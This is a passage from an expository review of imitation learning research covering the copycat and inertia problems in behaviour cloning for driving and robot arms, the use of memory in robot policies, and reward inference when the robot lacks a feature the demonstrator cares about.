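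| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied a great deal between runs, so the distance is the stronger evidence.

They fix this by finding out experimentally which inputs the policy should ignore. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs blanked out, which gives a policy for every subset. They then run some of these policies and fit a formula that credits each input separately for the rewards. The formula is necessary because a state with 30 numbers has about a billion subsets, too many to test individually. In the two control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough to identify the correct inputs.

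This works only if the previous action is a separate input. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the inputs of one task so that each number combined all of them, the reward fell from −137 to −145. It fell further, from −140 to −165, in a version that used the demonstrator's advice instead of trials. A more serious problem for driving is that, during the trials, policies that rely heavily on the wrong inputs control the car.

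Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, instead vary the starting situation of a run. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influenced the demonstrator. The method doesn't require a reward or extra questions to the demonstrator, but they tested it on only two small control tasks.

### When more recordings make the problem worse

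A car's speed also reflects its past actions, so a policy with a single camera frame and a speedometer can have the same problem. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, call it the *inertia problem*. In their recordings from the CARLA simulator, a stationary car nearly always stayed stationary in the next frame. Their policies learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, then stopped too often and had trouble restarting.

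The team counted a run as an inertia failure if the car stood still with the accelerator unused for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data. The next table shows the percentages of runs for 10 and 100 hours of demonstrations from one simulated town. Timeouts include the inertia failures.

| Test | Success, 10 h | Success, 100 h | Timeouts, 10 h | Timeouts, 100 h |
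|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training town, empty | 97 | 96 | 1 | 2 |
| Training town, regular traffic | 83 | 87 | 0.3 | 3 |
| New town and weather, empty | 91 | 55 | 4 | 42 |
| New town and weather, regular traffic | 57 | 43 | 6 | 28 |

With 100 hours of data, the policy ran 78% of the red lights in the new town, compared with 64% with 10 hours, so the extra timeouts there did not come from stopping at more red lights. Codevilla and colleagues' explanation is that most extra driving data repeats the same few behaviours, so examples of the common pattern accumulate faster than the rare exceptions to it.

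The policy needs the speedometer to tell whether to speed up or slow down, so Codevilla and colleagues kept it and trained the image-processing part of the network to predict the car's speed as well. To do this from an image, the network has to pick up visual cues such as free road ahead or the colour of a light, which the policy can then use too. In the new town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty roads, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still failed to restart.

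The gain in dense traffic may be partly luck. Retraining the same network with a different random seed could change its success rate there by up to 38 points, even when training started from weights learned on ordinary photographs. On empty roads the change was at most 4 points, so the large gain there is more convincing.

### Hiding the past at random

ChauffeurNet receives a map-like view from above that includes the car's positions over the last eight seconds. Bansal and colleagues warn that a network could learn to stop at stop signs only when those positions show the car already slowing down. Such a network would predict the stops in recorded driving well but would never start to stop when driving the car.

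They therefore removed the trail, except for the current position, from a random half of the training examples. In those examples, the network has to use the road, the signs and the other vehicles. They also left out recordings in which the car stood still for a long time, where copying works best.

The final network responded correctly in 20 simulated scenarios with stop signs and 20 without them, and it drove a real car. However, every version in the published comparison used the random removal, so the results do not show how much the removal contributed. It was clearly not enough by itself, because the version that used no other measure hit a parked car in about half of the tests on a narrow street and sometimes got stuck behind it.

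Random removal could also fail because a network can detect whether the trail is present. It could learn to copy its previous action when the trail is present and use the road only when the trail is missing. Since the trail is always present when the car drives, the network would still copy. In tests by Wen and colleagues, a version of this method did worse than ordinary cloning with history on five of six simulated robots.

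### Removing what only the last action explains

Wen and colleagues wanted to keep the useful part of the history, such as the speed of other cars, and discard the part that only helps with copying. Their network has an *encoder*, which turns the recent observations into a list of features, and a *decoder*, which chooses the action from those features. They train a third network, the *adversary*, to predict the demonstrator's previous action, and they train the encoder to make that prediction difficult.

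The next action is usually the same as the previous one, so removing all information about the previous action would also remove information useful for choosing the next. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action, so the encoder is not rewarded for removing what that action already reveals. At the frame where the light turns green, the correct action is to accelerate. If the features still indicate braking, the adversary can infer that the previous action was to brake, and the encoder is penalized. The nurse's next injection arm reveals the last one, so a policy that imitates the nurse could keep that information without penalty.

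They also add noise to the features and penalize the encoder for every bit of information it passes on. The experiments used simulated robots whose state contained joint positions but not speeds, so the policy needed more than one reading. The table gives average rewards for four of the six robots. Its fifth column is for DAgger, an older method in which the policy practises and the demonstrator corrects it.

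| Robot | One reading | Two readings | Two readings, adversary | DAgger, 1,000 queries | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,240 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Walker | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |

Ordinary cloning did better with two readings than with one on five of the six robots, so history helped despite the copying. Wen and colleagues measured the copying by how well a network could predict each action from the previous nine, and the cloned policies' actions were more predictable than the demonstrator's on every robot. Some cloned HalfCheetahs never started to move from rest, like the car at the light.

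The Hopper results also show that prediction error can be misleading. A version with the adversary but without the added noise and the information penalty had about ten times the error of ordinary cloning in predicting the demonstrator's actions, but earned more than twice the reward (683 against 293).

The method did not significantly improve performance when the input was images, as it usually is in driving. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) replaces the adversary with a simpler method. One part of the network learns to predict the *change* in action, a_t − a_{t−1}, from the history. During the long wait at the light, this change is zero in every frame, and knowing the last action does not help predict when the change will stop being zero. A second part takes the current image and the first part's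 internal features, and outputs the action. Training the second part does not alter those features, because it might otherwise learn to recover the last action from them.

They tested it on driving routes in CARLA. The table gives the average number of successful runs out of 100 in the training town.

| Method | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 38 | 13 |
| History, ordinary cloning | 67 | 34 |
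| History, past frames removed at random | 70 | 36 |
| History, adversary | 58 | 31 |
| History, more weight on unexpected changes | 74 | 42 |
| History, DAgger | 70 | 43 |
| History, predicted change | 78 | 52 |

In many failures of ordinary cloning, the car stopped for an obstacle and never restarted. Chuang and colleagues also took cases where the car was moving and the policy had chosen to keep going, and replaced the history with copies of the current frame, as if the car had been standing still. The ordinary policy then stopped in 41% of these cases, and the new method stopped in 16%.

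Policies given single frames did so badly partly because the team withheld the car's speed. In the earlier CARLA study by Codevilla and colleagues, a policy given one frame and the car's speed, and trained on the same 100 hours, succeeded in 87% of runs in regular traffic and 42% in dense traffic. The two studies may differ in other ways, but much of the benefit of history in this table could come from inferring speed, which every car already measures.

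Seo, Hwang and colleagues, in *Regularized Behavior Cloning for Blocking the Leakage of Past Action Information*, return to the aim of the adversary but compute a penalty directly:

L = L_BC + α · L_leak

L_BC is the ordinary cloning loss. L_leak measures how strongly the network's features still depend on the demonstrator's previous action once the next action is known, and α sets the weight of this penalty. L_leak is computed with a statistical formula that compares pairs of examples, so it doesn't require training a second network against the first, which is often unstable.

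The penalty raised the simulated walker's score from 53 to 80 with two readings, on a scale where the demonstrator scores about 100. On a CARLA lane-following task with images, it raised the score from 53 to 73. The adversary reached 57 on that task, and Chuang and colleagues' method reached 25. Their method did worse than ordinary cloning in all nine settings that Seo and colleagues tried.

Seo and colleagues attribute this reversal to the older method's lack of an explicit penalty on dependence. The set-ups also differed, since Seo and colleagues used a fixed image-processing network and an easier driving task without the routes and traffic of the earlier tests. Each team's method came first in its own comparison, so the rankings are weak evidence of which would work best in a new system. Both teams found that ordinary cloning with history can be improved, and that finding is more reliable.

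Driving performance depends heavily on α, and the value that removed the most information about the past action did not always produce the best driving. Seo and colleagues chose α by running the policies in the simulator, and they describe finding a good value from recordings alone as an unsolved problem. This weakens the claim that the method needs no practice.

### Does the history have to go?

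The opposing view is that history is harmless and the problem comes from training on a fixed set of recordings. When a policy trains by driving, the history contains its own actions, and the policy learns from what happens next.

DAgger does this by letting the policy drive, asking the demonstrator for the right action at each point, and adding the answers to the training data. In the red-light example, the original recording contains a single frame with a green light and the brake on. If the copying policy then sits at the green light for ten seconds, DAgger adds 100 more such frames, all with the answer "accelerate", so copying the previous action no longer predicts the data well.

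In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study cases where the demonstrator knows something that the policy has to discover. Suppose the demonstrator knows that the road is icy and drives gently, while the policy has to find out from how the car slides. In the recordings, the demonstrator drives fast only on dry roads. A cloned policy that happens to set off fast may take its own speed as a sign that the road is dry, because it treats its past actions as if an expert had chosen them. Swamy and colleagues prove that learners that practise can recover from such early mistakes. In several control tasks, these learners used history to work out the situation, while history made learners that didn't practise perform worse.

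DAgger's results in the robot table support this. With 1,000 queries, it matched or beat the adversary on all four robots and came close to the demonstrator on three. The driving results are less clear. Even with 150,000 queries, DAgger succeeded in only 43 of 100 runs in dense traffic, compared with 34 for ordinary cloning, and it had fewer successes than the method that predicted changes. Practice also requires letting a faulty policy drive and having someone judge the right action in situations that may already be dangerous.

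Better coverage in the recordings might make practice unnecessary. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) shows how to correct, under certain assumptions, for the difference between the situations the policy gets into and those the demonstrator got into. One assumption is that, for some constant C, the policy gets into no situation more than C times as often as the demonstrator did. The policy's error rate while driving is then at most C times its error rate on the recordings.

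For the copying policy at the light, the error rate on the recording is 1/300. The demonstrator was at a green light with the brake on in one frame out of 300, while the policy stays in that state almost forever, so C is about 300. The bound is then 300 × 1/300 = 1, and the policy is wrong nearly all the time. Giving that frame 300 times the weight would correct this. The driving table includes a similar method, which puts more weight on unexpected changes.

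A longer history makes this harder. If the state covers the last second instead of just the last action, the copying policy soon reaches a state in which the light has been green for a second and the car has not moved. The demonstrator never did this, so C is infinite and no weighting can help. More data doesn't necessarily help either. When Codevilla and colleagues used ten times as much data, more cars failed to restart. The recordings would have to include late starts, recoveries and other situations that good drivers avoid.

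The opposing view is right that history itself does not cause the copying, and robot arms need history for tasks in which they must remember earlier steps. But that view's remedy depends on practice or unusually varied demonstrations. Someone who has only ordinary recordings still needs to limit what the policy can learn from its past actions.

### Same history, different destination

Tests on recorded drives favour copying because the rest of a drive usually follows from how it began. Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, built a benchmark to remove this advantage. They took 3,888 scenes from Waymo's public driving data, kept the first second of each, and generated other destinations that required turning, changing lanes or going straight. This gave about 9,100 scenarios in which the policy drives a simulated car among other cars that react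 to it.

The experiment compared an imitation network, a policy trained only by reinforcement learning, and a combination of the two. The combined policy learns from rewards for progress, smoothness and avoiding crashes, and its state includes the imitation network's internal features. The table gives percentages of runs.

| Scenarios | Policy | Reached goal | Collision | Left the road | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
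| Original | Imitation | 51.0 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 32.7 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 4.4 | 33.9 | 56.0 | 5.7 |
| | Combined | 58.0 | 27.3 | 14.2 | 0.5 |
| New destinations | Imitation | 30.8 | 15.6 | 8.9 | 44.7 |
| | Reinforcement learning | 4.1 | 32.8 | 56.3 | 6.8 |
| | Combined | 49.6 | 22.3 | 26.8 | 1.3 |

With new destinations, the imitation network reached its goal much less often, while the combined policy's success rate fell less and it almost never got stuck. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the combination makes driving safer and more adaptable. The claim about adaptability is fair, but their table contradicts the one about safety. On the new destinations, 49.1% of the combined policy's runs ended in a collision or off the road, twice the imitation network's 24.5%. Stopping for no reason can be dangerous, but it is usually better than a collision.

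The benchmark also measures more than copying. "Stuck" covers every run that neither reached the goal nor crashed, so it includes cars that drove well to the wrong place. The combined policy had the destination in its state, but the imitation network did not. The researchers instead picked whichever of the network's six predicted paths ended nearest the goal. Some of the network's failures may therefore come from the missing destination rather than from copying previous actions.

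Zhou and colleagues also tried multiplying the penalties for collisions and leaving the road by five. Compared with equal weights, fewer cars left the road but more collided, and the total crash rate rose slightly, from 49.8% to 51.2%.

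## Robot arms that need to remember

Suppose a robot arm has to find keys in one of six drawers. It opens a drawer, finds nothing and closes it. The camera image now looks the same as before the search began, so a policy whose state is the latest image cannot tell which drawers it has already tried. In *BPP*, Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran this task on a real robot. The policy with only the latest image tended to open and close the same drawer repeatedly and succeeded in two of 18 attempts.

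Many of the strongest robot policies nevertheless see only the latest image or two. One reason is that researchers had often found that cloned policies did worse with a longer history, as in the copycat problem. Another is that a robot needs its next action within a fraction of a second, and *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) shows that processing many images one by one soon takes too long. The usual benchmarks also gave designers little reason to add memory. According to *RoboMME* (Dai, Fu and colleagues, 2026), policies can do well on most earlier benchmarks from the current observation alone, because the scene shows what remains to be done.

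### Measuring dependence on past actions

Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, checked whether newer policies still copy. They compared regression policies, which output a single estimate, with *diffusion policies*, which turn random numbers into a sequence of actions by removing noise in several steps. If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a regression policy may average the two and steer the arm into the obstacle, while a diffusion policy can choose one side.

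Their measure relies on a small network that predicts each action from earlier actions. They train it separately on demonstrations and on the policy's own runs, then compare its errors on runs held back from training:

predictability ratio = error on demonstrations / error on the policy's runs

A ratio above 1 means the policy's actions are more predictable from its earlier actions than the demonstrator's are from theirs, which is a sign that the policy is copying its earlier actions. They are less predictable than the demonstrator's when the ratio is below 1. The main text describes a prediction based on only the last action, but an appendix describes one based on the last 15.

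Suppose an arm moves left (−1) or right (+1) at every step, and the demonstrator reverses direction at random on 10% of steps. The best prediction of the next action from the last one is 0.8 times the last action, with a mean squared error of 0.36. For a copying policy that reverses on only 1% of steps, the best such prediction has an error of about 0.04, so the ratio of the demonstrator's prediction error to the policy's is 9. For a policy that tosses a coin at every step, the error is 1 and the ratio is 0.36.

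On three simulated tasks, the regression policies had ratios above 1, consistent with the older findings. The diffusion policies had ratios of roughly 0.01 to 0.1, although they received the last 16 observations. Torne and colleagues conclude that the diffusion policies use past actions too little.

The ratio measures how regular the actions are, which isn't quite the same thing. A policy that reverses at random on 10% of steps scores a perfect 1 even if it always reverses at the wrong moment. A low ratio could also result from failure, since an arm that has lost its grip may move erratically. On two of those three tasks, the diffusion policy with 16 observations never succeeded.

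### Training a policy to predict its past actions

The remedy, *past-token prediction*, trains the policy to output the past actions in its window as well as the next ones, so the network has to retain information about how the arm has moved. This training raised the ratio to about the demonstrators' level. The table gives success rates in percent. The last two tasks require memory, and the last column is for a regression policy trained without past-token prediction.

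| Task | Diffusion, 2 images | Diffusion, 16 steps | Diffusion, 16 steps, predicts past actions | Regression, 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 67 | 59 | 62 | 31 |
| Placing a square on a peg | 79 | 17 | 89 | 78 |
| Hanging up a tool | 51 | 0 | 75 | 40 |
| Transporting an object | 60 | 0 | 67 | 51 |
| Returning a block to its start | 28 | 20 | 98 | 100 |
| Longer version of the peg task | 12 | 3 | 93 | 89 |

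Past-token prediction greatly improved the diffusion policy. But the regression policy did about as well on both memory tasks without it, so the objective seems to fix a weakness of this diffusion policy rather than provide something every policy with a history needs. Adding the last 16 actions to the diffusion policy's input did not help.

On four real-robot tasks, such as moving exactly two scoops or swapping one mug for another, policies with past-token prediction succeeded 70% of the time on average, compared with 15% for policies without history. Policies without history replaced the wrong object or miscounted the scoops. Policies with history but without past-token prediction missed grasps and placed objects inaccurately, and they almost never succeeded on three of the four tasks.

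### Keeping only the key frames

Mark and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is *coverage*, meaning that the demonstrations contain too few of the histories a policy can produce. If each attempt to scoop sugar can succeed or fail, ten attempts can produce 1,024 sequences but only 11 possible counts of successful scoops. A demonstrator who rarely misses supplies very few of those sequences. A policy that receives the whole history will soon encounter a sequence absent from the demonstrations, even though it needs only the number of successful scoops.

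Big Picture Policies gives the policy the current image and a few *key frames* from earlier. Once a second, the system asks a vision-language model (a model that answers questions about images) a simple yes-or-no question about the images from the robot's wrist cameras, such as whether a drawer is open. It keeps the first image in each run of yes answers as a key frame. The model takes three to five seconds to answer, so the newest key frames are not yet available when the robot is running. To match this delay, training also withholds key frames from the last three seconds.

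The next table compares this with three alternatives, each trained on 200 or 250 demonstrations. "Regular history" means four or five past images taken at equal intervals. Past-token prediction used the same images as regular history.

| Task | Time covered by regular history | Latest image | Regular history | Past-token prediction | Key frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer search | 25 s | 11.1% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
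| Two handfuls of marshmallows | 12 s | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
| Mug replacement | 12 s | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Stacking puzzle (partial score) | 40 s | 6.5% | 21% | 52% | 56% |

The paper's headline gain of nearly 70% is a relative increase in the average score, from 31.8% to 53.6%. That average includes the stacking puzzle, where the percentages are points for correctly placed pieces. Key frames and past-token prediction each completed the puzzle in only two of 18 attempts. In the drawer search, key frames succeeded six times and the latest image alone succeeded twice, a difference that could be luck. Key frames from the start of a run stay available throughout, while the regular history covers only 25 seconds of a search that can take 90. This longer reach may explain part of the gain.

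Past-token prediction probably failed in the drawer search because the arm makes the same movement when it leaves an empty drawer as when it has failed to grasp the keys, so remembering the movement is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

The strongest evidence for the coverage argument is an experiment in which training a network to predict what it needed to remember made a simulated robot perform worse. The robot had to enter the code 1112134, and the researchers trained its network to predict how many buttons it had already pressed. The predictions improved on new demonstrations, but on the policy's own runs their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the share of correctly entered digits fell from 56% to 19%. The network had learned signs of progress that held only in the demonstrators' histories.

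Key frames move some of the risk to the vision-language model. In the marshmallow task, the model sometimes counted an empty-handed drop as a handful, and the robot then pressed the "finished" button too early. The same mistake would be harmful if the robot were counting doses. Designers also have to write the question for each task, so they must know in advance which events matter. The same is true of any past quantity they add to the state by hand.

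### More demonstrations and a different architecture

If coverage is the problem, more demonstrations should help. Mark and colleagues collected 900 for the mug task, and with enough of them the regular history worked as well as key frames. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied this much more thoroughly in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*. They trained almost 200 policies on five simulated tasks, using half, all and twice the typical number of demonstrations for each task.

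Three of the tasks need no memory, and for these the history ranged from one to 20 steps. Lifting an object worked equally well at every history length, even with 25 demonstrations. In the block-pushing and peg tasks, a long history lowered success when data was scarce, but the drop shrank as demonstrations were added. For the peg task, it was no longer statistically significant at 200 demonstrations.

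In the other two tasks, the arm moves a block from one of two places to the centre and later returns it to where it came from. Agarwal and colleagues measured skill and memory separately. *Manipulation completion* is the share of runs in which the arm returns the block to either place, and *contextual success* is the share of those runs in which it chooses the correct place. If the arm returns the block in 100 of 200 runs and chooses correctly in 90 of those, completion is 50%, contextual success is 90% and overall success is 45%.

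When the arm grasped the block, 12 demonstrations were enough for good results with long histories of up to 48 steps. When it pushed the block, which slips and turns easily, policies with histories of up to 80 steps did worse than short-history policies after 24 demonstrations, but improved greatly with 48 demonstrations. Contextual success was high throughout, and the long-history policies that failed did so mostly because they had not learned to push well, rather than because they lacked memory.

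This split does not cleanly separate failures of memory from failures of skill. Contextual success excludes every run that failed earlier, and some of those runs may also have involved memory failures. A lack of memory can also look like a lack of skill. Four steps of history were too few to show whether the arm was moving to the centre or back from it, so the grasping policy switched between the two, moved jerkily, hit things and missed its grasp.

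The architecture also mattered. The diffusion transformer, which Torne and colleagues had used, failed in many of these simulations even after Agarwal and colleagues enlarged it. A network that can weigh each past step separately, through *cross-attention*, did best with long histories and little data. The choice of architecture may explain why the plain 16-step policy did so badly in the first table. But in a marshmallow task on a real robot, all three architectures performed similarly well with 92 steps of history and 100 demonstrations. Mark and colleagues succeeded only 25% of the time with a regular history and 250 demonstrations, but they used a different robot and a history of just four past images.

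The 2026 results also cast doubt on past-token prediction. Agarwal and colleagues' ordinary policies already predicted their past actions, as the original diffusion policy does, but still got worse with long histories when data was scarce. Much of the 2025 method's benefit seemed to come from another step, which trains the image-processing part on short histories and then freezes it. Torne and colleagues had treated that step as a way to save memory and time. Mark and colleagues found that freezing reduced performance on the code-entry task from 55.5% to 43.5%, so it is not a dependable remedy.

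For small datasets, Agarwal and colleagues propose training one policy on histories of many different lengths. With half the usual data, this policy succeeded 1.25 to 2 times as often as the best policy with a fixed long history. Each result comes from the best checkpoint of a single training run, so small differences between methods mean little. The effect of the amount of data is more convincing because it appears across several tasks.

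*Workspace Models* (2026) still calls plain long histories infeasible because robot data is usually limited. The two positions are closer than they sound, because twelve demonstrations may be enough to learn to return a block by grasping it, but a household robot would need to handle far more varied histories.

### What remains of the copying problem

These studies weaken the view that a longer history leads policies to copy the last action, but they don't weaken the explanation behind that view. In one of Agarwal and colleagues' comparisons, policies with longer histories predicted new demonstrations better but succeeded less often, as the cloned driving policies did. The history still contains patterns that hold only while a demonstrator is in control. Copying the last action is one of these patterns, but apparently no longer the main one in modern robot arms.

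Part of the change is that newer policies predict a whole series of actions at once. On Mark and colleagues' robot, 50 actions cover one second. Repeating the last action is a good guess for the next fiftieth of a second but a poor one for the next full second. When Mark and colleagues shortened the series to 10 actions, the policy with history did much worse, while a policy that received the true progress directly hardly changed. The regression results also suggest that copying was never the full explanation. The regression policies did better with history on five of the six tasks, even though their actions were too predictable on the three tasks where Torne and colleagues measured this.

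None of the three teams tested driving. Copying may still be a serious problem in driving, because a driver at a red light holds the same command for 30 seconds, which a working arm rarely does.

More varied training data may solve much of the remaining problem. The *MEM* system gives a large robot model up to 54 seconds of images and a written summary of earlier events. Its developers think their large and diverse training data may explain why it performed well without any measure against copying. But some failures persist in smaller systems. With a regular history, the marshmallow robot sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty hand, replaying the demonstration regardless of what its cameras showed.

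A policy can also react to its memory without using it correctly. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026), in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It*, examined a policy that had returned a block to its original tray in all 20 trial runs. They constructed pairs of histories that began at different trays but ended with the same image and arm position. Switching the history changed the policy's next actions in all 64 pairs, but the policy headed for the correct tray only 73% of the time. It chose correctly for both histories, under all three random seeds, in just 20 pairs. Most of the errors involved one of the four trays. These errors did not show up in the trial runs, perhaps because the policy can correct an early wrong move.

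### Task success and safety

The three main studies measured task success, not safety. Agarwal and colleagues mention collisions and saw some policies bump the gripper into the marshmallow bowl, but they did not count these events. Task success is a poor substitute for a safety measure because a run can succeed and still be unsafe. In *SafeStage* (2026), which tested four robot policies, 23.9% of all runs completed the task while breaking a safety requirement.

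*SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how memory might affect safety, because many of its rules refer to past events. Under one rule, a gripper that has touched raw food must not touch anything clean until it has been sanitised. The gripper can look clean in the latest image and still be contaminated. To check the rule, a monitoring program therefore stores whether contamination has occurred, information that a memoryless policy lacks.

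In tests on 50 simulated kitchen tasks, each of five policies broke at least one rule in 29% to 42% of its runs. RLDX-1, the only policy with a memory, had the largest share of runs that were both successful and safe. This is encouraging but weak evidence that memory helps, because RLDX-1 differs from the others in much more than its memory. The contamination rule doesn't help isolate memory's effect either, because the tasks force the robot to break it. A proper test would train the same model with and without memory and count violations of rules that it could have obeyed.

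## A robot that learns a reward with a feature missing

A cloned policy learns which action goes with which observation, but not what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. *Inverse reinforcement learning* uses the same demonstrations to estimate the demonstrator's reward, then looks for a policy that maximises that reward. If the estimate is right, the robot can act sensibly in situations the demonstrations didn't cover. But the robot can only consider rewards built from the features it has. If the demonstrator cares about a feature the robot lacks, the robot may attribute their behaviour to the wrong one, much as a cloned policy can treat a dashboard lamp as the reason for braking.

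*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studied this with a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. In one experiment, people guided the arm by hand to keep the cup away from their bodies. The robot had a feature for distance to a laptop on the table but none for distance to people. From some of the demonstrations, it inferred that people wanted it to avoid the laptop.

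### Inferring weights from a demonstration

The robot assumes that the person is minimising a cost (a negative reward), which is a weighted sum of features:

C(x) = θ₁Φ₁(x) + θ₂Φ₂(x) + θ₃Φ₃(x)

Here x is a complete path of the arm, each Φ is the total of one feature along that path, and each θ is that feature's weight, which the robot has to infer. The three features are the arm's squared speed, its distance from the table, and how far it reaches into a sphere around the laptop.

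People don't demonstrate perfectly, so the model only makes cheaper paths more likely:

P(x | θ, β) = exp(−β · C(x)) / Σ exp(−β · C(x̄))

The sum runs over the paths x̄ that the person could have chosen. β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0, every path is equally likely, and as β grows, the person becomes almost certain to choose the lowest-cost path. If there are two paths whose costs differ by 1, the person takes the lower-cost one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3.

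The robot starts by giving all the weightings equal probability. It then multiplies each weighting's probability by the demonstration's probability under that weighting, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Nobody can list every possible path, so Bobu and colleagues compared each demonstration with 1,500 computer-generated ones. They considered 19 weightings and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100. They gave every weighting the same overall size because otherwise doubling all the weights and halving β would leave the probabilities unchanged, and β would have no fixed meaning.

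### When the laptop explains the demonstration

In an invented example of the error, a robot arm can take a direct path or a detour, and the person always chooses the path that avoids their body. The robot's only features are path length and closeness to the laptop.

| Layout | Path | Length | Close to laptop | Close to person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop beside the person | Direct | 1 | 1 | 1 |
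| | Detour | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Laptop away from the person | Direct | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | Detour | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the robot assumes that β is 3 and considers two explanations, that the person cares only about length or only about the laptop. In the first layout, the person takes the detour, which has a probability of 5% if they care about length and 95% if they care about the laptop. The robot therefore assigns a 95% probability to the laptop explanation, and a second demonstration in the same layout raises this to 99.8%.

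In the second layout, someone has moved the laptop. The direct path is now shorter and avoids the laptop, so the robot carries the hot coffee close past the person. The demonstrations may even have made the robot more dangerous. If both paths were equally long, a robot that had learned nothing would pass the person half the time, but this one would do so every time.

More demonstrations in the first layout can't correct the error. The two closeness columns are identical there, so the robot assigns to laptop closeness the weight that belongs to closeness to the person.

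### Low rationality as a warning

Many methods fix β in advance, so they must attribute every demonstration to some weighting of the features. Bobu and colleagues instead estimate β together with the weights.

Suppose the person demonstrates the detour in the second layout. It is longer than the direct path and closer to the laptop, so it is worse on both of the robot's features. Under either explanation, its probability is 50% at β = 0, 27% at β = 1 and 5% at β = 3. Its probability also falls as β rises under any positive mixture of the two weights. The best estimate of β is therefore zero, and the robot can explain the person's choice only as random. When the estimate of β is low for every weighting, the robot probably lacks a feature that matters. It can then stop and ask, or leave its weights unchanged.

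The first layout gives no such warning. The probability of the detour under the laptop explanation rises with β, so the robot infers a high β along with the wrong reward. The warning returns if the robot sees one demonstration from each layout, because the probability of both under the laptop explanation is 25% at β = 0 but only 4.5% at β = 3. The demonstrations need to be varied, since more detours in the first layout, however many, would only make the robot more confident.

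The warning also gets weaker as the robot's set of possible rewards grows. If the robot could use negative weights, it could explain the second detour by inferring that the person likes laptops. Bobu and colleagues allowed only positive weights, but they expect the same difficulty with any very flexible reward, because some version of the reward may fit almost anything a person does.

### Demonstrations from twelve people

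Twelve people gave demonstrations in four experiments. When they tried to avoid the laptop, which the robot had a feature for, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right weighting with high confidence. The clearest demonstration gave a β estimate of about 100. The estimate from all 12 together was about 1, because two people had come too close to the laptop.

When people instead tried to keep the cup away from their bodies, the robot spread its belief over all the weightings at the lowest values of β, which is the intended warning that a feature is missing.

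The laptop error appeared when the same task began from a different position. Some people's paths also happened to avoid the laptop, and a demonstration from this group gave a high β for the weighting that counts only the laptop. Others ignored the laptop and took the shortest path around their own body, and their demonstrations gave a low β. With all twelve demonstrations combined, the laptop-only weighting was slightly favored over the others, but confidence was lower than when the robot had the right feature.

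A low β does not always mean that a feature is missing. In the fourth experiment, people had to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot had a feature for this. The optimal path drops to the table at once and stays there, but most people lowered the arm gradually. As a result, the right weighting was unclear from a single demonstration, though it could be identified from all twelve together. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people behave.

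### Learning from a push

People can also correct a robot by pushing it while it works. In an earlier paper, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, describe a person who pushes the arm away from their body. The push also changes the arm's height above the table, which the robot does have a feature for, so it wrongly learns to stay closer to the table. The usual update is

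new θ = old θ − α · (features of the corrected path − features of the planned path)

where α sets the size of the step. Any feature that changed gets a new weight, whether or not the person meant to change it.

The 2018 method first checks how efficient the push was. It calculates u\*, the weakest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and compares it with the actual push u:

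β̂ = k / (2 · (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

Here k is the number of directions in which the person can push. Suppose there are two, and only downward force changes the height. A push of 3 units down and 4 sideways has a squared strength of 25, but a push of 3 straight down would have lowered the arm just as much with a squared strength of 9. The estimate is 2/(2 × 16), or about 0.06. A push of 3 down and 0.5 sideways gives an estimate of 4. People don't usually waste effort, so a large sideways force suggests that height was not what they wanted to change. (Correlation can hide the problem here too. If the easiest way to get the arm away from someone's face is to push it straight down, the push looks like a perfectly efficient request for a lower path.)

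The robot then scales its update by the estimated probability that a known feature explains the push. To calibrate this, Bobu and colleagues recorded pushes from 12 people and computed β̂ with different features available to the robot. β̂ was significantly higher when the robot had the feature the person was correcting.

In a second study, 12 people corrected the height or the angle of a cup. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, it ended up significantly closer to the desired path with the new method than with the usual update, and participants reported less unintended learning. When the robot had the feature, the two methods did not differ significantly, though a study this small could easily miss slightly worse performance from the new method. Participants did not rate the robot as better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted with the new method. This is expected,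 because a robot that disregards a push it can't explain still hasn't learned to keep away from people.

### Wrong assumptions about the alternatives

The probability of a demonstration also depends on the paths the person could have chosen instead. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheap one. A robot that assumes they saw both infers that they like flashy packaging and high prices. Similarly, someone who can't lift a robot's heavy arm over a laptop might guide it past their own body, and the robot could conclude that they don't mind it passing close to them.

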